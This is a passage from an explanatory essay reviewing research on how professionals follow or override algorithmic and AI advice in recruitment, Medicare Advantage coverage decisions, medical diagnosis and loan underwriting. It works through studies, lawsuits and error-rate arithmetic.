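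A third of the professionals decided without AI. The rest saw each applicant's characteristics along with grades from one of two models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" model used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

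Participants barely followed either model. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. However, the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants, so the advice was probably better than an employer could expect with new ones.

The grades still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair model they showed no such preference, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

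The European Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that people "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both summaries fit the data. If a model favours men in every comparison, even a weak influence consistently pushes decisions towards men, and women lose out over many decisions. An employer could easily miss this when it sees staff go against the model's output nearly half the time.

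Several things could explain why these professionals followed the advice much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The applicants differed in visible ways, such as education and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. The professionals also had to state which characteristics they valued before they saw any applicants. The child welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, who seldom changed their decisions because of a score, had also formed a view before seeing it. But a 12-choice experiment about adding numbers is not much like recruitment either. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

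### Recruiters filling real jobs

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran a field experiment with working recruiters and real vacancies. On the recruitment platform micro1, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI. The researchers randomly divided these applicants between two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The other group also saw a report with the AI's ratings of the applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group had chosen them.

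The report changed whom recruiters chose. About 48% of the applicants shortlisted with it were rated at least "mid-level" on every skill, compared with 23% of those shortlisted without it. Recruiters who saw the report also accepted people with lower résumé scores. Their choices were better by the hiring manager's standards, with 46% of their shortlisted applicants passing the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without the report. Because the shortlists included only 140 people, the true difference in pass rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

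The report contained evidence that a résumé lacks, so these recruiters had good reason to be influenced by it, and in that respect it looks like a supplement. The report also linked to a video and transcript of the interview, but recruiters on the platform usually don't open them. These recruiters may therefore have switched from relying on the résumé score to relying on the AI's ratings, and done better because the ratings were more informative.

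A second experiment, for a junior programming job, had a result in the same direction but was less conclusive because it had only 70 finalists. Recruiters could shortlist any of the 19,133 applicants who had not completed the AI interview, but in practice they did not consider these applicants. This is closer to removing applicants before review than to following a recommendation.

Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1. Each recruiter stayed in one condition, so if only a few took part, a difference in skill between the groups could explain some of the gap. The researchers did not measure job performance, and passing an interview does not guarantee doing the job well.

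Combining recommendations with manual searches produced the fairest lists in a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for suitable people in a database of over 180,000 CVs. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches made there between April 2023 and July 2025, each for a different vacancy. Every search began with a list of 100 recommended people, which recruiters consulted for 37,070 vacancies and skipped for 21,695. The screen hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

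Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means recruiters contacted a larger share of the men. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they consulted it. If they had simply contacted the people at the top of the list, it would have been about 0.70.

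Recruiters who consulted the list did not simply accept its ranking, since the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. They then searched by hand for more people, for whom the ratio was 0.876. The overall ratio of 0.854 implies that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list. This is far below the near-total conformity in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, although Jobindex recruiters had thousands of other people to choose from, while Wilson's participants had a handful.

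It is much less certain that consulting the list made the recruiters fairer, because they chose when to use it, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. The ratio varies widely by occupation. Even when compared only with CVs in the same field, it was 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. If recruiters tended to skip the list for jobs like the electricians', searches made without it would look less fair even if the list had no effect.

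Kaya and Bogers' averages suggest that something like this happened. The algorithm also produced lists for the vacancies where recruiters skipped them, and the ratio in those lists must have been roughly 0.03 to 0.05 lower than in the lists that recruiters consulted. The recruiters cannot have caused that difference, so the vacancies must have differed. The difference is about as large as the 0.041 gap between the recruiters' results with and without the list (the paper reports 0.063, which does not match its two averages), so the choice of vacancies could explain the whole improvement. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random selection of vacancies.

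Better recommendations may also make recruiters less careful, an effect Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers describe his research, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a higher-quality one.

*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) examines how workforce diversity changed when one of Sweden's largest food retailers moved from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. The company had hoped for more diversity, but Bursell and Roumbanis found from its job applications and employment records that diversity fell, mainly because of how managers and the algorithm interacted rather than because of bias in the algorithm. This kind of comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because other things about the company may have changed at the same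 time. But if their explanation is right, an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the problem.

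## Healthcare: predictions that limit care and advice that clinicians follow

Insurers use predictions to help decide how long to pay for care, hospitals use them to select people for extra help, and clinicians use them in diagnosis. If an insurer stops covering a patient's recovery in a nursing facility, the patient must leave, appeal or pay the bill, and can't turn to another insurer the way a rejected job applicant can apply to another employer.

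### What nH Predict estimates

Most of the public evidence on insurers comes from Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private companies a fixed amount per person to cover older people's healthcare. The companies keep more of it when patients recover somewhere cheaper. In *Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 staff report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on the average stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022, compared with $1,907 on 30 days of home visits.

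An insurer can refuse to pay for admission to a facility, or pay at first and end coverage later. NaviHealth has used nH Predict differently in these two decisions, but accounts of the tool often confuse them.

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over nH Predict, the company says the tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much physical function they will regain, and how much therapy and help at home they will need. It also shows where similar patients went when they left. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients who are already in a facility. They can approve more care, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can refuse it.

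According to UnitedHealth Group, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. For patients already in a facility, coordinators still use it to help choose when to review whether care remains necessary, although they can pick a different date.

Even this limited use could shorten stays. A review on day 16 can end coverage on day 17, more than a week earlier than a review on day 25 could. More frequent reviews also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient with three reviews would have a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of wrongly losing it. The forecast could therefore affect the outcome even if no medical director saw it. NaviHealth could measure this effect by reviewing randomly selected patients on a fixed calendar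 and comparing the length of their stays with that of other patients.

The 1% target for lengths of stay that Ross and Herman reported would have a much stronger influence. For Frances Walter's forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Nobody could manage one patient's stay that precisely, so naviHealth presumably applied the target to averages. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with an average forecast of 17 days. The forecasts add up to 850 days, and the target allows 8.5 more. One patient who needs an extra two weeks would exceed that allowance unless the coordinator sent others home early. Whether the coordinator could approve more care for one patient and still meet the target would then depend on how quickly the others recovered, which is not one of Medicare's criteria.

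If managers enforced the target, it constrained coordinators, but the evidence about medical directors is weaker. UnitedHealth's declarations are formal statements to a court, but the company has a lot to lose, and a forecast can influence a physician who doesn't officially rely on it.

### Denial rates with and without the tool

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, began using naviHealth in July 2019. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained UnitedHealthcare's figures for requests to admit patients to nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. The company refused 8.7% of these requests in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. For nursing facilities alone, the refusal rate grew ninefold.

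This timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealthcare was introducing other kinds of automation in the same years. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because some insurers temporarily relaxed their admission rules. In Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, a UnitedHealthcare spokesperson says the Senate report "mischaracterizes" the programme and the company's clinical practices.

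A later comparison makes it less likely that nH Predict caused most of the refusals. In a letter to the company, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, which they took as a sign that the company had not improved. But if coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023, as UnitedHealth maintains, the refusal rate did not fall afterwards.

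NaviHealth also refuses many requests for types of care where, by its own account, it has never used the tool. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. These hospitals have their own admission criteria, so their rates are not comparable with those for nursing facilities, but they show that naviHealth can refuse care on a large scale without nH Predict. The insurer's policy may matter more than its software. Alternatively, staff may have absorbed expectations from the tool and kept applying them after they stopped using it. None of these figures covers decisions to end coverage partway through a stay, for which nH Predict is still used.

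The Senate investigators also found evidence about a less famous tool, a model that UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021. It approved some requests automatically and left the rest for staff. According to a committee's minutes, reviews became faster and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. The explanation in the minutes was that earlier reviewers had missed evidence against approval. This may be correct, and a good supplement to human judgment would help reviewers find such evidence. But reviewers who receive only the requests that a model declined to approve may also start out expecting to refuse them. UnitedHealthcare could have checked by asking doctors who did not know about the model to review the additional refusals.

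CVS, another large insurer, tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought should be refused. A reviewer who later saw such a model's output could not know how far savings had influenced the cut-off for approval.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to refuse care, and they want to represent everyone who was refused care this way.

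A federal judge dismissed most of their claims in 2025 because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is now about whether they did. The patients do not have to prove in this lawsuit that they were medically entitled to more care.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and whether the designers intended the tool to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The disciplinary records could confirm or refute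 the former employees' account of the 1% target. The court did not make UnitedHealth disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the patients will not be able to rerun the tool with one detail changed, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and does not expect the case to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027.

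The latest dispute concerns the patients' argument that they overpaid for insurance that did not deliver the promised human decisions. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The patients replied in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known about this part of their case for months.

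### Why 90% is not the error rate

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the complaint alleges only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. The 90% rate doesn't measure how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

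Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that an appeal would have reversed. The share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is then

a × r + (1 − a) × u

With a = 0.002 and r = 0.9, this could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%, depending on u. It equals 90% only if patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the true figure lower. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, so we can't safely assume that the denials they did not appeal were correct.

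A random sample of denials avoids this problem. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had such a sample reviewed and found that 13% of the requests Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. The sample covered many insurers and all kinds of care, so 13% isn't naviHealth's error rate either, but it shows how much a figure for all denials can differ from one for appeals.

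nH Predict forecasts a number of days of care, and people then decide whether to continue coverage, so even a reliable figure for denials would not be the tool's error rate. Measuring its accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with the days of care patients needed, including patients whose coverage was not cut short.

HHS OIG's later report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reviewed on appeal. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When naviHealth's refusals were appealed,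 insurers reversed 97% of them.

By the same formula, insurers reversed 0.18 × 0.95 = 17% of all refusals. If every patient had appealed and the success rate had stayed the same, the figure would have been 95%. Both figures are high, given that a refusal can keep a patient in hospital for days while they wait.

The 97% may not be evidence against nH Predict, even though it is close to the lawsuit's 90%. The inspectors examined admissions in June 2024, about a year after UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for them. If that is true, people made those mistakes without it. The result still weakens the company's defence in the lawsuit, which depends on the quality of its physicians' individual reviews.

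Healthcare Dive reports that the inspectors acknowledged they could not tell from their data which refusals were inappropriate. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. In those cases, a reviewer could have been right to refuse on the evidence available, and the insurer right to approve once it had the correct paperwork. This probably explains some reversals, but UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Either its first reviews were very poor or it approved nearly everyone who appealed, regardless of merit. Insurers concede less readily where care is more expensive. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term hospitals.

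In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals of care patients were likely to appeal and which appeals were likely to succeed. The company could use such a model to correct its mistakes before patients appealed, or to refuse care mainly to patients who were unlikely to appeal. In the second case, a low appeal rate would be even weaker evidence that the refusals were correct.

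### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna used a much simpler tool, and the evidence that its doctors contributed little is stronger. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the tool, PxDx, which compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna covered for a given diagnosis. When a claim did not match, a doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

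That comes to about 100 hours. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Doctors may have read a few claims carefully, but most of these refusals must have been the same whichever doctor signed them. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve any claim, but under this process they had no time to look for a reason to do so.

Cigna's PxDx system makes no predictions about the patient. Cigna responded that the system is not artificial intelligence, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody loses care because the review takes place after treatment. However, the patient may still be billed for that treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered lists Cigna among the insurers still fighting lawsuits over such systems.

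Nobody has published a comparable figure for how long medical directors spend on each case involving nH Predict. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 how many staff and doctors review these requests and how many requests they handle. Dividing the doctors' working hours by the number of cases that reach them would at least show whether careful review was possible. Without this information, it is hard to enforce the rules that require insurers using algorithms to consider the individual patient.

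### Who gets extra care

Hospitals also use predictions when offering patients extra care. Many run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra nurses, appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are limited, so hospitals want to find the patients who need them most.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined a commercial score that one large hospital used for this purpose. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their doctor information from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. It made no such request for patients below the 55th percentile.

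The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, which the hospital treated as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until this difference disappeared, which raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

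The doctors could have corrected much of this, because they knew their patients and could see their records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number at each score but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted chronic illnesses at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' choices therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between 18.3% and 26.9%, and even that could have been due to chance.

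This is good evidence that involving doctors did not correct the score's errors. It is weaker evidence that the score changed the doctors' judgement, because the researchers could not observe whom the same doctors would have chosen without it. Doctors may have considered factors other than the number of illnesses, such as whether a patient would keep appointments. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol. The score clearly controlled which patients the doctors were asked to consider.

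These results describe an older version of one product. The researchers took them to its manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools. A hospital can run the central test itself by checking whether patients from different groups with the same score are equally sick.

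### Correct and incorrect advice in diagnosis

In diagnosis, the clinician usually assesses the same patient as the software and can reach any conclusion. Researchers can also tell more easily than in hiring whether the person or the software was right.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first assessed two patients without help and were right 73% of the time. They then assessed six patients with an AI's predictions. Three of these predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone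 aged 80 or over.

The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, so this kind of explanation did not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. Such a tool could still do more good than harm in practice, since a real model would not be wrong in this way for half of its patients. If it used ordinary predictions for 90% of patients and biased ones for 10%, the average effect would be 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = +1.5 points. The 10% would still be worse off, and if they were all over 80, the hospital would have a serious problem that its average did not show.

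Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

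In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to estimate the chance of various diseases from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI's predictions were confident and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

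The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combined the evidence perfectly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates drew on the same image. Suppose one in ten similar patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a certain shadow is six times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 6 to 9, a chance of 40%. If the AI gives a high estimate because of the same shadow, the chance is still 40%. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence will multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, a chance of 80%.

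A clinician can therefore undervalue an AI in general and still be misled by it in a particular case. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, hospitals would usually do better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help. This conclusion may not hold for other models or tasks, or for radiologists who have had more time to learn when the AI is reliable.

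It is also hard to predict who will benefit from AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists reading X-rays from 324 patients. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted whose performance would improve. Incorrect AI predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

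### Trials with newer systems

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to check its answers. Each assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Since only half of its cases came with faulty advice, the loss on those cases may have been nearer 28 points.

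The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It was also small, and the doctors did not examine real patients. But it measures the effect of the advice directly, and it suggests that training does not remove that effect.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of advice matters, as the experience of the Douglas County caseworkers suggested it might. The trial randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion before giving their own, to see it afterwards, or to use only ordinary reference sources. The groups scored 85%, 82% and 75% respectively, and the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. The AI alone scored 90%. With advice this good, clinicians lose little by seeing it first, so the result does not show whether forming their own view first would protect them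 from wrong advice.

Vignettes also leave out most of what happens in a clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool it studied checked what clinicians entered in the patient's record and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

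The strongest evidence of a benefit to patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, a randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images with the highest scores. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

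Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which the earlier screening may have missed. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's requirement that AI screening be no worse.

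Besides advising radiologists, the AI in this trial removed the second radiologist for most women, so no colleague could catch what the first had missed. The remaining radiologist could still call any woman back for further tests. Judging by the trial's results, the change was worthwhile, though the trial can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking them.

Clinicians who get used to such help may also judge differently without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and differences in patients or workload could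 explain the drop. If the AI did cause the drop, a hospital that measures the tool's benefit by hiding its output from experienced users will overestimate that benefit, because some of the errors the tool prevents will be ones doctors would not have made before they started using it.

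## Credit: cut-offs, overrides and the records that scores create

A loan officer's decisions are easier to judge than a recruiter's because lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repay. Lenders also tend to specify in advance which scores an officer may overrule, so an investigator can work out fairly precisely how much a lender leaves for people to decide. But lenders have no record of how refused applicants would have repaid.

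### From a score to a decision and a price

Pauker and Kassirer's rule for medical cut-offs works for loans too. If a loan earns G when the borrower repays and loses L when they default, lending is profitable on average as long as the chance of default is below

G / (G + L)

If a good loan earns $400 and a bad one loses $3,600, the lender should refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. If it charges more interest, so that a good loan earns $900, the limit rises to 20%. Lenders therefore often use the score both to decide whether to lend and to set the interest rate.

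Having an officer review every application would be wasteful. Suppose a review costs $50 and lets the officer spot half of the applicants who would default, without turning away anyone who would repay. Applicants with a 10% chance of default earn the lender nothing on average without a review, but $130 each with one, after paying for the review. For applicants with a 1% chance, a review prevents only $18 of losses, which is less than it costs. At 40%, the lender would lose money even after rejecting half of the defaulters. The lender therefore does best to approve the safest applicants automatically, refuse the riskiest and have officers review those in between.

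Outside this review band, an officer needs permission to override the score. A lender may cap the number of overrides, reserve them for senior staff or forbid them.

Many scoring systems also give the officer reason codes, which list the facts that lowered an applicant's score most, such as large credit card balances. If the officer knows that the applicant has since paid off the cards, the officer can correct the record or argue for an exception. An officer who overrides the score may have to choose a reason, such as proof of extra income, from another list. Managers can later check whether loans approved for that reason default more often. This second list can also limit discretion, because an officer with a good reason that isn't listed may have no authorised way to override the score.

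### How many of 1,000 applicants a person can affect

Suppose a lender refuses applicants who score below 600, approves those who score 680 or more and sends the rest to an officer. It lets officers override up to 5% of the automatic refusals and 2% of the automatic approvals.

| Score | Applicants | Usual treatment | Outcomes an officer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 300 | Refusal | 15 |
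| 600 to 679 | 200 | Manual review | 200 |
| 680 or above | 500 | Approval | 10 |

Officers can affect at most 225 of the 1,000 outcomes, and the score determines the other 775. In principle, any of the 300 refused applicants could be among the 15 whose refusals officers overturn, but someone has to notice them first.

The officers will make a difference for even fewer people. If the lender replaced them with a single cut-off at 640, it would approve half of the review band. If the officers approve 30 people in the band who score below 640 and refuse 20 who score above it, they change 50 outcomes. Even if they also use every override, human judgement changes the result for only 75 applicants, or 7.5%.

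The manager who sets the cut-offs may affect more people than the officers do with overrides. If 60 applicants score between 580 and 599, lowering the first cut-off to 580 gives all of them a review, four times as many people as the officers could help.

### The dispute over 620

A cut-off set by someone outside the lender can influence how carefully the lender examines an applicant. In the US mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, one such cut-off was a FICO score of 620, FICO being the standard US measure of credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had cautioned against lending to people who scored below that.

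In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) used this line to study securitisation, the bundling of loans for sale to investors. They argued that investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, so lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 620 rather than 619. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower's income is secure, because someone else will bear most of any loss.

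Their data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which borrowers had provided little proof of income, more than twice as many went to borrowers scoring just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often, although they should have been slightly safer. The difference was 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or about 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

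More careful screening below the line would explain both results. Suppose 200 people apply with a score of 619 and 200 with a score of 620, and 12 in each group would default if approved. If the lender approves everyone at 620, 6% of those loans default. If it examines the applicants at 619 closely and approves only the 100 it considers safest, five of whom default, the rate is 5%. The lender has then made twice as many loans at 620 as at 619, and a larger share of them default.

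Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that lenders screened differently on either side of 620 but disputed the reason. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, and again at 660, but the share of loans sold did not. They concluded that lenders had taken the cut-offs directly from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose guidelines set out when to examine an applicant more closely. Underwriting software, which lenders use to assess applications, then spread the cut-offs through the industry.

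Keys and colleagues also pointed to laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia, which they said had temporarily made loans harder to sell. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold. They also found that lenders kept using the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying loans.

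Bubb and Kaufman's criticism of the original data is convincing, but it did not end the dispute. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and bank-held loans and still found that securitisation affected how lenders screened subprime loans with little documentation.

Under either explanation, a one-point difference in score, which barely predicts repayment, changed how much human attention an applicant received. An applicant at 619 was more likely to meet a sceptical officer, and one at 620 was more likely to get a loan they could not afford. An investigator who asked only whether officers could override the score would miss this effect, because the score had already influenced how carefully the officers looked.

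### Officers who changed the score

Loan officers can also influence the score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank that forbade overrides. Its system rated each applicant for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), automatically refused anyone with a rating worse than the cut-off, and set the interest rate for the rest. The rating combined the applicant's income, debts and other details with an outside score from the credit agency SCHUFA. EU judges later treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions in themselves where lenders draw strongly on them.

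An officer could not contest a refusal, but could change the applicant's details and ask for a new rating. Officers had an incentive to do this because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers defaulted. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week.

The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application, but a little-used risk management system kept them all, which most officers did not know. It held 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. In one case from May 2009, an applicant for a €4,000 loan had debts of €23,000 and a rating one step too low for approval. The officer raised the recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, cut the recorded debts to €10,000 and got an approval. The officer then changed the debts to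 €19,000, and the application was refused again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

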